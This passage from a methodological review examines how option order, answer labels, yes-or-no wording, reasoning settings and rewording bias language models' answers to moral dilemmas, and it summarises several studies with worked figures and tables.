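| B: Y | A: X | 0.5 |

X averages 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so the position bias is 0.4. It averages 0.7 when labelled "A" and 0.5 when labelled "B", so the label bias is 0.2. Together they make up the 0.6 that looked like position bias alone in the two-order design. The stance is still 0.2. Repeating the four arrangements with a second set of labels, such as two symbols, gives the full 2 × 2 × 2 design with eight prompts per item.

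Half of these prompts list "B" before "A", an order that disrupted some of the models Oh and Demberg tested. Researchers should therefore compute the stance separately for each order before combining the results. The design also leaves the question itself unchanged, so it cannot detect a general tendency to affirm what is asked.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran a larger factorial experiment. They gave GPT-4 triplets of sets, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They varied the order of the sets, the order of the labels, the type of label (letters or symbols), the question ("closer" or "farther") and whether the model had to explain its answer. The five two-way choices gave 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets. Because they drew the sets at random,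 an unbiased model would have chosen each position and each label about half the time.

GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of cases and preferred "B" to "C" in 74%. The biases interacted. When the prompt used the "closer" question and listed the letters in their usual order, GPT-4 chose "B", the first option, 92% of the time. The least biased prompt for GPT-4 was not the least biased for Llama 3.1, so researchers cannot rely on one format for every model.

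Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts brought the two sets almost exactly level, at 50.01% for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1. This is expected from a balanced design, and Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin toss is also unbiased. A separate test with single words provides better evidence for aggregation, because it also made the similarity judgements more accurate on an external but noisy measure. Brucks and Toubia recommend at least balancing order and labels where the full set of prompts is impractical.

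### Are there neutral labels?

In Brucks and Toubia's experiment, replacing letter labels with symbols reduced GPT-4's label bias but increased its order bias. GPT-4 chose the option labelled "%" over the one labelled "*" in only 54% of cases, but it chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54% with letters. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on order when labels provide weaker cues. In Llama 3.1, symbols reduced neither bias. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not remove the biases.

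*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) used rare symbols with no natural order as option labels and found that models still favoured some of them, though these preferences changed unpredictably when the symbols moved. Huang found that new labels could reverse a position bias. One Gemini model tended to choose the first option when the answers were "yes" and "no", and the second when the labels were neutral.

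A safer approach is to vary the labels so that a model's preference for one label does not consistently favour the same option. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave each option a randomly assigned identifier. They asked models which of two Moral Machine characters to sacrifice, covering every pair of 50 characters in both orders and four wordings, for a total of 9,800 prompts before any repetition. Random identifiers keep label preferences from biasing the averages, but like random order, they do not show how much the labels affected a particular pair.

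Researchers disagree about whether labels or positions matter more. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomised the two separately and found that the bias towards the label "A" tended to be stronger than the bias towards the first option, especially in small models. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) used much longer lists, and its control with reversed numbering indicated that most of the bias came from the order of the options, not a preference for particular numbers. The answer probably depends on the model and the format, which is a reason to cross the two factors instead of assuming that one is harmless.

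### A tie, or a failed measurement?

If a model answers "A" regardless of which outcome carries that label, its stance is zero. The model may have no preference and give a default answer because the prompt requires one. Alternatively, its answers may contain no information about the outcomes, in which case a researcher who records a tie is recording indifference that the answers don't show.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend the first reading. They asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, and fitted a utility to each state, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They sent most prompts ten times and averaged over both orders, so a model that always chose "A" was counted as evenly split between the two options. In their best example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were receiving $3,000 or a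 car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. So the model defaulted to "A" at a sum between two that produced clear preferences, where a person might also be undecided.

They also report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fit. This is weaker support than they suggest. Utilities describe outcomes, so they cannot predict an answer that depends on position. Averaging out the effect of position should therefore improve the fit whether that effect comes from indifference or from a fault.

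Other studies also found that order matters most between closely matched options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models rejected plainly worse investments, and their preferences were visibly unstable only near indifference. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found the same concentration of order effects in multiple-choice questions, but these have correct answers, so a model that wavers between close options is uncertain which is right rather than indifferent.

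The car example shows why "tie" is too exact a word. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, it could be indifferent between the car and the money at both sums only if the extra $500 were worthless to it. A strong default to "A" hides any weaker preference, so this kind of answer shows at most that the difference was too small for the test to detect.

For some models, scoring answers as ties can wrongly suggest indifference. Llama 2 almost always answered "(B)" in Oh and Demberg's control task. Scoring those answers as ties would imply that the model did not care whether anyone died pointlessly, but it is far more likely that it failed to process the question.

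Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) provide a different test of the indifference reading in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, the model chose it for every pair. Without the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared, even though they had asked about each pair in both directions. If GPT-4o handled indifference only by choosing a fixed default, averaging over the two directions would have left the countries tied. Asking in both directions therefore cannot be relied on to recover a tie that the model would report if it had a neutral option.

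Chawla and colleagues avoid classifying pairs one by one. Their statistical model includes a share of purely random choices, α, and gives the probability of choosing i over j as

p = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(θi − θj)

where θ is each option's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. This suits models that refuse to weigh two lives and say they are picking at random. However, once a study averages over both orders, a model that always picks the first option looks the same as one that tosses a coin. A high α cannot tell them apart.

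Whether researchers score answers that follow option position as ties or as failed measurements can change a headline result considerably. For example, a model given ten dilemmas between young and elderly people might save the young in both orders in six and follow position in the other four. If the four are ties, the young survive 80% of the time and the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.6. If they are failed measurements, the AMCE is 1.0 but rests on six dilemmas. Researchers should report both figures and the number of items behind the difference. To help choose between the two scorings, they can also include items with obvious answers and a graded series, such as sums of money. If the model follows position only when the options are close, scoring a tie is reasonable. If it also follows position on the obvious items, the researcher should discard that format for that model.

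### Three or more options

Six options, as in some of Jotautaitė and colleagues' dilemmas, have 720 possible orders, but rotation needs only six of them to put each option in every position once. With four options, the rotations are WXYZ, ZWXY, YZWX and XYZW. However, rotation mostly preserves which option follows which, so it does not balance any effect of neighbouring options, and Ok and colleagues note that it can miss changes that other orders would reveal.

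Moving a single option is less informative. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and found that some models avoided D, but acknowledges that this test cannot show whether they avoided the letter or the last position.

Option order needs more careful control when lists are long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* tested models on lists of up to 160 options and found that they favoured options nearer the start as the lists grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Even with ordinary multiple-choice questions, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found that reordering the options could reduce performance by 13% to 75%, according to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values. They suspected that this happened because models were unsure which of the leading answers to choose, combined with position preferences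 that varied from question to question.

### Correcting the bias statistically

Balancing multiplies the number of prompts, so some researchers estimate the label bias and remove it instead. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, introduced a method called PriDe. It reorders the options of a few items to estimate how much a model favours each letter regardless of content, then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining items by that preference. Suppose a model's general preference is 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and on one question it gives "A" a probability of 0.55 and "B" 0.45. Dividing gives 0.55/0.6 = 0.92 for "A" and 0.45/0.4 = 1.13 for "B", so the corrected answer is "B".

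The method needs the model's probabilities, or many samples to estimate them. *GYROval* concludes that for models that return only text through a company's server, reordering the options is the only workable remedy.

Even with full access, a correction can reduce one part of the bias and leave another. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, asking each question in every rotation. They measured the flip rate, here the share of questions on which the chosen option changed between any of the rotations. They also measured the skew, which is how unevenly the changing answers fell on the letters. A common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, is exactly the product of the two:

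bias score = flip rate × skew

A flip rate of 0.8 with a skew of 0.1 gives a score of 0.08, and so does a flip rate of 0.2 with a skew of 0.4, even though order changes most of the answers in the first case and only a fifth of them in the second.

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a reversal method, which multiplies the probabilities an option receives in each order and its reverse. PriDe reduced the skew towards particular letters by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Reversal removed about a third of the flips and reduced the skew by about a quarter. The methods looked similar on another common measure, the range in accuracy when the correct answer moves from letter to letter. This range fell from 16.7 percentage points to 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with reversal, and 5.3 with PriDe followed by reversal.

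Two options have only two possible orders, so an order and its reverse cover them all. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels a steady preference for earlier letters but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Correcting by reversal also made some answers consistently wrong. The share of questions that a model got wrong in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Moral dilemmas have no answer key against which to check for such errors, so a lower flip rate after a correction is not enough to show that the answers now follow the model's view of the options.

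## Yes-or-no questions and the pull of the verdict

If a study asks only whether someone should act, researchers cannot tell a respondent who tends to say "no" from one who disapproves of acting, even if the options are balanced. They can tell the two apart by also asking whether the person should refrain. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put both kinds of question to people and language models.

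### "No" to both questions

Their first experiment compared several models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 scenarios. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Some prompts asked the model for advice, while others asked it to emulate a person's decision. Nine scenarios were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, and in these the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 were dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with the balance of costs and benefits. In these, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people did.

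The second experiment, with 474 people, reversed the questions. In an invented example, a doctor can save several patients by breaking a hospital rule. One version asks whether the doctor should break the rule, and the other asks whether the doctor should keep to it. Anyone with a settled view has to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" on both, so their advice depended on which version they received. People's answers also moved a little with the wording, but showed no such lean. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives the sample as 490 and names GPT-4o as the exception among the models. A third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, found the same biases in the models.

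A pair of reversed questions can distinguish four tendencies:

| Tendency | "Should the doctor break the rule?" | "Should the doctor keep to the rule?" |
|---|---|---|
| Towards breaking the rule | Yes | No |
| Towards keeping to it | No | Yes |
| Towards "no" | No | No |
| Towards "yes" | Yes | Yes |

The second row can result from respect for the rule or from omission bias, a preference for inaction that people have too. Most dilemmas cannot separate these causes, because the option with the better consequences is normally an action and the rule-following option is an omission (Baron and Goodwin, 2020, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*). Separating them takes additional dilemmas in which following the rule requires action. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a rule, which points to omission bias. A study that uses only standard dilemmas and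 asks only whether to act will therefore record the same "no" whether it comes from respect for a rule, a preference for inaction, or a habit of answering "no".

In a fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. Neither the untuned version nor Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments, did. This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, but the evidence comes from a single model family. An untuned model that answered nearly at random would also show no bias, so Centaur is probably the more informative comparison.

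### Why reversing the question does not identify the cause

When a prompt ends "answer yes or no", a model may favour "no" because it produces the word itself too readily, because "no" is the option printed last, or because it tends to reject whatever the question asks. Reversing the question changes which action "no" stands for, but "no" is still the same word, still printed last, and still a rejection. Sending the same two prompts a thousand times would measure the bias more precisely without showing which of the three causes it.

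The cause determines which corrections work. A position bias disappears from the average once half the prompts say "no or yes". A pull towards the word "no" remains after that change but should disappear if the model answers with letters. A pull towards rejecting would remain after both changes, and would also affect a safety system that asks a model to approve or reject requests, whatever words the system uses.

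Huang designed the 1.35 million trials to separate the three. Huang took 19 of the 20 dilemmas word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The trials covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, each a combination of a model and a reasoning setting. Every trial was a new request with no memory of earlier ones. Several Claude configurations refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

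### A measure of stance without yes or no

To see how far a yes-or-no format distorts a model's judgement, a researcher must also measure that judgement another way. Huang used ratings. A typical prompt asked how morally acceptable an action was on a scale from 0 to 10. Others used a scale from 0 to 100, reversed the scale so that high numbers meant "unacceptable", or asked whether the action was right or whether one should do it. Half the prompts asked about the action and half about its alternative. Every combination of these variations was used, making 24 prompts per dilemma.

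The stance, θ, is the rating of the action minus the rating of the alternative, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model rates the action at 7 out of 10 and the alternative at 4, θ is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. At +1, the model fully endorses the action that costs and benefits favour; at −1, it fully endorses the rule; and 0 is a tie. The subtraction cancels any tendency to rate everything high or low, and reversing the scale cancels a preference for large numbers.

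The ratings were fairly stable. Across equivalent prompts, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, whereas across dilemmas it covered at least 1.35 of the 2 available points. For the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between responses to the same dilemma came from changing the prompt, and only 10% was random variation between repeats of the same prompt. When Huang repeated a rating prompt, the model gave the same answer every time in 40% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. Repeating one prompt can therefore make a result look much more certain than it is. The wording of the question caused the largest share of the variation, though some of that may be legitimate, since an action can be acceptable without being what one should do.

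Ratings can also reveal real moral disagreement. On the Rwanda dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash gave the action a stance of +0.99, while the average for leading models was −0.67 and the human figure, converted from the choices people made in Cheung and colleagues' study, was −0.19. Gemini's rating is unlikely to be an artefact of format, because the model kept the same view when the scale was reversed, argued for the same conclusion in its written explanations, and chose the action when answering in its own words.

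### Separating the word from its position

The next step varied two features of a yes-or-no prompt, giving four versions that were otherwise identical. The question was either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a given action, and the instruction listed the answers as either "yes or no" or "no or yes".

Let the contrast be the probability that the model supports the action when asked whether it approves, minus the probability that it supports the action when asked whether it opposes. Supporting the action means answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A consistent respondent scores 0, one who always says "no" scores −1, and one who always says "yes" scores +1. The two orders then give

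contrast with "yes" first = word + position

contrast with "no" first = word − position

so the average of the two contrasts is the pull of the word, and half their difference is the pull of the position. A negative position figure means a lean towards the answer printed last.

With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a contrast of −0.91 in the usual order, which corresponds to answering "no" about 95% of the time, whichever question it received. The word accounts for −0.70 of this contrast and the position for −0.21, which implies a contrast of about −0.48 when "no" came first. Swapping the order would therefore have halved the apparent bias but still left a large one. The exact size is uncertain because the model often failed to give a readable answer when "no" came first, and only 43% of the planned sets of four prompts were complete.

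### Separating the word from the verdict

The −0.70 still combines the effect of the word with the effect of the verdict, because "no" always rejects what the question asks. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels. One version told the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, another reversed the meanings, and both appeared with each order of the answers and with each verb. The resulting eight prompts give separate figures for the label, the position and the verdict. The verdict figure, called verdict attachment, measures the pull towards affirming (positive) or rejecting (negative) what is asked, whichever label carries the answer.

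The table shows seven configurations. The first three columns of figures come from the yes-or-no prompts and the last from the prompts with letters.

| Configuration | Usual contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
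| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" almost entirely disappeared when it answered with letters, which suggests that the bias was towards the word itself rather than towards rejecting things. A thoughtful respondent who neither approved nor opposed an action might also say "no" to both questions, but would reject both when answering with letters too. This evidence is more limited than the evidence from the yes-or-no prompts because only 11 dilemmas had complete sets of readable answers in letters.

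GPT-5.6-Luna shows the opposite pattern. Its contrast on the usual test was −0.08, close enough to zero that most researchers would call it unbiased. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning it affirmed what was asked 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent respondent. Verdict attachment was similar with "1" and "2" (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), and was positive in all 15 combinations of five label pairs and three reasoning settings. Survey researchers call this kind of tendency in people acquiescence.

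An earlier version of Huang's paper, which covered fewer models, concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every leading model. The newer models changed that conclusion. Testing with one pair of labels is also not enough, because Sonnet 5's verdict attachment was +0.26 with letters and −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

Huang's own data cast doubt on the idea that a pull towards "no" cancels out Luna's pull towards affirming in the usual test. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", with their meanings swapped in half the prompts, Luna leaned towards the phrase "I do" (+0.29). With the Chinese words for "yes" and "no", it had almost no preference for either word. Neither test showed a strong aversion to affirmative words. The pull towards affirming may instead arise only in some formats. The prompts with letters also have to explain that one letter stands for "yes" and the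 other for "no", so a model could be choosing a letter because it is printed beside "yes".

### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

All these figures rest on the assumption that approving of an action is equivalent to not opposing it, but a torn respondent might have some sympathy for both sides. Cheung and colleagues had reversed their questions differently, asking about one course of action and then the other. Huang therefore repeated all the yes-or-no and label prompts with full reversals of that kind for three configurations.

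| | "Approve" / "oppose" | Question fully reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, usual contrast | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, usual contrast | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, pull of the word | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment with letters | +0.42 | +0.13 |

Cheung and colleagues' finding holds up well for the two Claude models, whose lean towards "no" was, if anything, stronger with that study's kind of question. Luna's verdict attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13 on the three main label pairs, none clearly different from zero. A pull towards the word "no" also appeared, which the first test had not found.

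Random variation is unlikely to explain the change. The repeat included some prompts identical to the originals, and although Luna changed its answer to about 14% of them, its average stance on them moved by only 0.001. Luna probably affirms too readily when asked whether it approves or opposes, rather than in general. Researchers need at least two ways of reversing the question, as well as neutral labels, to claim that a model has a general pull towards "yes" or "no".

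Nobody has put the full set of prompts to people. Huang takes the human figures from Cheung and colleagues, whose participants did not lean towards "no" when the question was reversed. People might still show verdict attachment with letters, so it is too early to call Luna's version of the bias inhuman.

### Robust, or merely decided?

As with option order, the effect of wording can disappear from the averages when a model holds firm views on the chosen dilemmas. To tell such a model from one that wording hardly influences, Huang fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers, with the ratings supplying the stance:

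P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P is the probability of supporting the action, and σ is again the logistic function. The shift, m, is how far a change of wording moves the model along its own rating scale, in opposite directions for a question and its reversed version. The last parameter, s, describes how sharply choices follow ratings. When s is small, the model switches from almost never supporting actions to almost always supporting them as θ crosses zero, and a larger s makes this change more gradual.

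Two configurations with almost no measured pull towards either word show how the parameters help. The two rows on the expected effect were calculated by putting the fitted values into the formula.

| | GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pull of the word | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Size of the shift, m | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| s | 0.299 | 0.049 |
| Expected effect at a tie (θ = 0) | 0.05 | 0.53 |
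| Expected effect at θ = 0.5 | 0.03 | less than 0.001 |
| Dilemmas near the model's tie | 17 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash appear equally unbiased in the averages, but the averages are good evidence only for GPT-5.4 mini. It was close to undecided on nearly every dilemma, so a bias would have been easy to see, and very little appeared. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured one side on 15 of the 18 dilemmas, which left little room for a bias to show. On a dilemma where it was evenly split, the fit predicts that changing the question would move its probability of supporting the action by about 53 percentage points.

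Neither conclusion is secure. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 mini's shift runs from −0.12 to +0.09, and a shift of 0.12 would move its answers by about 20 points at a tie. Gemini's estimate depends heavily on three dilemmas, and its interval nearly reaches zero. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was only 0.03, so nearly all its choices were all-or-nothing and the fit gave little information about its bias. Studies should therefore include dilemmas on which the model is undecided and report how many there were.

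Temperature and s both affect how variable the answers are, but they are different quantities. All the trials ran at temperature 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models, whose probabilities Huang could read directly, the estimated sampling temperature was 1.00 and 0.90, close to the actual setting. In both models s was about 0.3, and it roughly halved when they reasoned first.

If m and s describe the model rather than the dilemmas, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Huang recorded predictions for ten new dilemmas before decoding the yes-or-no answers. The predicted pull of the word was −0.44 and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. These predictions were close, but the fit predicted individual dilemmas poorly (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39), and for position the old average of −0.33 was a better prediction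 than the fit's. So far the parameters are more useful for diagnosing a suspiciously small bias than for forecasting.

### What reasoning changed

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can set the effort level. Turning reasoning on reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04.

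The improvement did not extend to every model or every part of the bias. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost all its position bias (−0.13 to −0.02) but kept its pull towards "no" (−0.15 to −0.16). GPT-5.4 mini had no measurable contrast without reasoning, but showed one of +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's usual contrast barely changed as effort rose (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Tracking only the usual contrast would have missed this effect of reasoning on Luna.

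The requested effort was also a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Huang found that at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. With an allowance of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A paper that reports results "with reasoning" based only on the effort setting may be describing a model that answered immediately, so researchers should report the number of reasoning tokens the model used.

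Reasoning can change a model's apparent moral position as well as its bias. At maximum effort, the stance computed from Opus 5's balanced yes-or-no answers rose by 0.32 towards the cost-benefit side, while its average rating barely moved (−0.02). The stance probably rose because s fell from about 0.2 to 0.03. In both settings the model rated 13 of the 18 actions slightly or clearly above the tie. When it had only a slight preference, its choices were mixed without reasoning but nearly always the same with it. The ratings suggest that reasoning mainly made Opus 5 more consistent in acting on the same views, but someone comparing only the yes-or-no answers might report that it had become more utilitarian.

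### Answers in the model's own words

If answer words and labels cause the problem, a researcher can leave them out. Huang asked 21 of the 23 configurations what they would do in each dilemma, told them to name a single course of action in their own words, and varied the request in 12 ways. Two models, one from Anthropic and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also among the models tested, then each classified the 23,035 replies as for the action, against it, or committed to neither.

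Both judges found the same clear choice in 97.5% of the replies. Where both returned a classification, they agreed 99.3% of the time, and all 159 disagreements were over whether the reply had committed to a choice at all. Without GPT-5.5's own replies, agreement was 99.2%. Because the judges are language models and could be biased, Huang also reversed the order of the options and gave the options neutral labels. Neither change reversed any clear verdict.

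Agreement was lower on hard cases. Huang read 120 replies selected for their ambiguity, without seeing the judges' classifications, and agreed with one judge on 88% and the other on 78%. Nearly all the differences again concerned whether the model had chosen a side. This is a real weakness for a study that counts refusals and hedges, but a small one for a study that only records which side the model took.

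Agreement between judges shows that the free-text replies were clear, but not that they reflect the model's moral stance. To test that, Huang compared the replies with the other measures across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87 both with the ratings and with the yes-or-no answers balanced across questions and orders. Sonnet 4.5 had the weakest correlation with the balanced yes-or-no answers, at 0.70, which is unsurprising because it said "no" to almost everything. Its free-text replies still correlated at 0.84 with its ratings, so they revealed its view of the dilemmas even though its answers to the standard question barely showed it.

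These correlations reflect only the order in which a model ranks the dilemmas, so they would be just as high if free text made the model more willing to act in every case. The Opus 5 example shows that such a shift can happen between other formats. The results therefore support using free text to learn which actions a model favours more than others, but give weaker support for using it to estimate the share of actions a model endorses, such as 60%.

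### How far the results extend

The dilemmas are a narrow sample. Most draw on historical events and come from published research, so they may have been in the models' training data. Huang also kept the stories fixed throughout. There are at most 18 independent items, however many times each model answered, and in simulations the study's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. That hardly affects a figure as large as −0.70 or +0.42, but the many small biases whose intervals barely exclude zero deserve little weight.

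Company updates are a further complication. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position bias shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name had not changed and its developer says it does not alter the weights behind a name. The contrast between "approve" and "oppose" on the same prompts stayed at −0.27. Huang could not identify the cause.

The software that sends the prompts may matter too. By default, Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers surrounded each dilemma with nearly 18,000 characters of instructions about software engineering. Haiku 4.5 followed the answer format far less reliably when Huang sent the prompt through a command-line tool instead of directly to the model, and its contrast differed by 0.23 between the two methods. Huang collected the two sets at different times, so changes in the model could explain some of that gap. GPT-5.5 gave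 much the same results either way.

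## Which prompt variants ask the same moral question

The right answer to a dilemma does not depend on which option comes first, so researchers can treat any effect of order as a distortion. Changes of wording are harder to classify. "I shouted at my sister" and "She shouted at her sister" can describe the same events, but a reader may trust one account more than the other. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a rewording changes the moral question before they count a different answer against a model.

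A workable test counts two prompts as the same moral question if a competent reader would see no morally relevant difference between them. A competent reader understands both texts and knows the range of moral views people hold. The range matters because people disagree about what is relevant. A strict utilitarian, who gives everyone's welfare equal weight, might say it makes no difference whether a hostage is a stranger or a brother. Most people think it does, so a variant that turns the stranger into a brother fails the test, even if the researcher is a utilitarian.

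| Kind of variant | Example | Is a changed answer an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Two vertical bars separate the instructions from the scenario | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "The brakes have failed" becomes "The brakes no longer work" | Yes, if readers agree that the meaning is the same |
| Narrator or point of view | "I shouted at my sister" becomes "She shouted at her sister" | Sometimes, because it can matter who tells the story |
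| Answering procedure | The model explains its reasons before its verdict instead of after | Yes if the same instructions merely move; not necessarily if the new procedure invites more thought or another kind of answer |
| Irrelevant added context | You smelled something foul earlier that day | Yes |
| Relevant added context | The hostage is your brother | No, and an unchanged answer may be the mistake |

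An error here means the two answers cannot both express a settled view of the dilemma, but it does not show which answer is wrong. A single changed answer is weak evidence because it may reflect random variation or a tie.

### Everyday conflicts, retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares several of these kinds on the same 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information, which produced 129,156 judgements of rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

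| Model | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Three runs on the original disagree | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |
| Average | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

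The surface edits removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that their effect is largely noise, because the average flip rate of 7.5% is below the 8.3% of posts on which a model's three runs disagreed. This comparison understates the effect of the edits. A flip means that one new run differs from the majority of three, which is less likely to happen by chance than a disagreement among the three. If a model gives its less usual verdict in 10% of runs, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a new run will differ from their majority only 12% of the time. Chance alone would therefore probably produce an average flip rate of about 3% to 6%. Surface edits seem to have had a small real effect, clearest in GPT-4.1.

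Some of that effect may not be error. One of the "surface" edits removed a sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A competent reader could easily think that sentence mattered.

Changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect. For 37.9% of the conflicts, verdicts stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. That figure counts conflicts, each of which four models judged in two rewritten versions, so the 24.3% flip rate better measures how often a given model changes its verdict on a given rewrite.

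"Viewpoint" is also an imprecise label, because most of the effect appeared without any change of grammatical person. The original posts were in the first person. One rewrite kept the first person but removed the forum's language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This rewrite flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other told the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", and flipped 27.3%. The models may have learned how this forum usually rules and applied that pattern to posts in its style. Rewriting a whole post may also change more verdicts than editing one sentence, whatever the viewpoint. A full paraphrase that kept both the first person and the forum's style would have separated these explanations, but the 11 rewrites did not include one.

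### Changing the procedure

The last two columns of the table come from a smaller test on 100 original posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. These changes may not be errors, since people also change their minds when they have to give reasons first. But almost as many verdicts changed when the same instructions were moved from the user's message to the system message, a separate block where developers put standing instructions. No reader would see a moral difference between the two placements. GPT-4.1 usually gave the same verdict on repeated runs, yet 39% of its verdicts changed.

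In a third procedure, the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, and another model classified their replies. The result differed from the original verdict 55% of the time, partly because 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The models were free to give advice instead of a verdict, so the difference does not show inconsistency.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than any change to the story, but their samples do not quite support that ranking. They tested procedure on 100 posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts fell equally into four categories. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of contested conflicts, where any change is more likely to flip the verdict. A fair ranking would need the flip rates for surface and viewpoint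 changes on the same 100 posts.

### Why earlier studies found more sensitivity to formatting

A flip rate of 7.5% is well below the averages of 16% to 58% that Oh and Demberg found with their 16 prompts. Differences between the models explain part of the gap. In Oh and Demberg's study, Llama 3.1 70B was far more consistent than the much smaller Llama 2 7B. Adding two vertical bars flipped 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, not far from the 7.6% that surface edits flipped in Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size.

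The tasks also differed. Many Reddit conflicts have an obvious culprit, while in a Moral Machine dilemma a model may have to choose between two groups it has no reason to rank. Even in the Reddit study, flips were concentrated in conflicts where the model had blamed everyone or no one.

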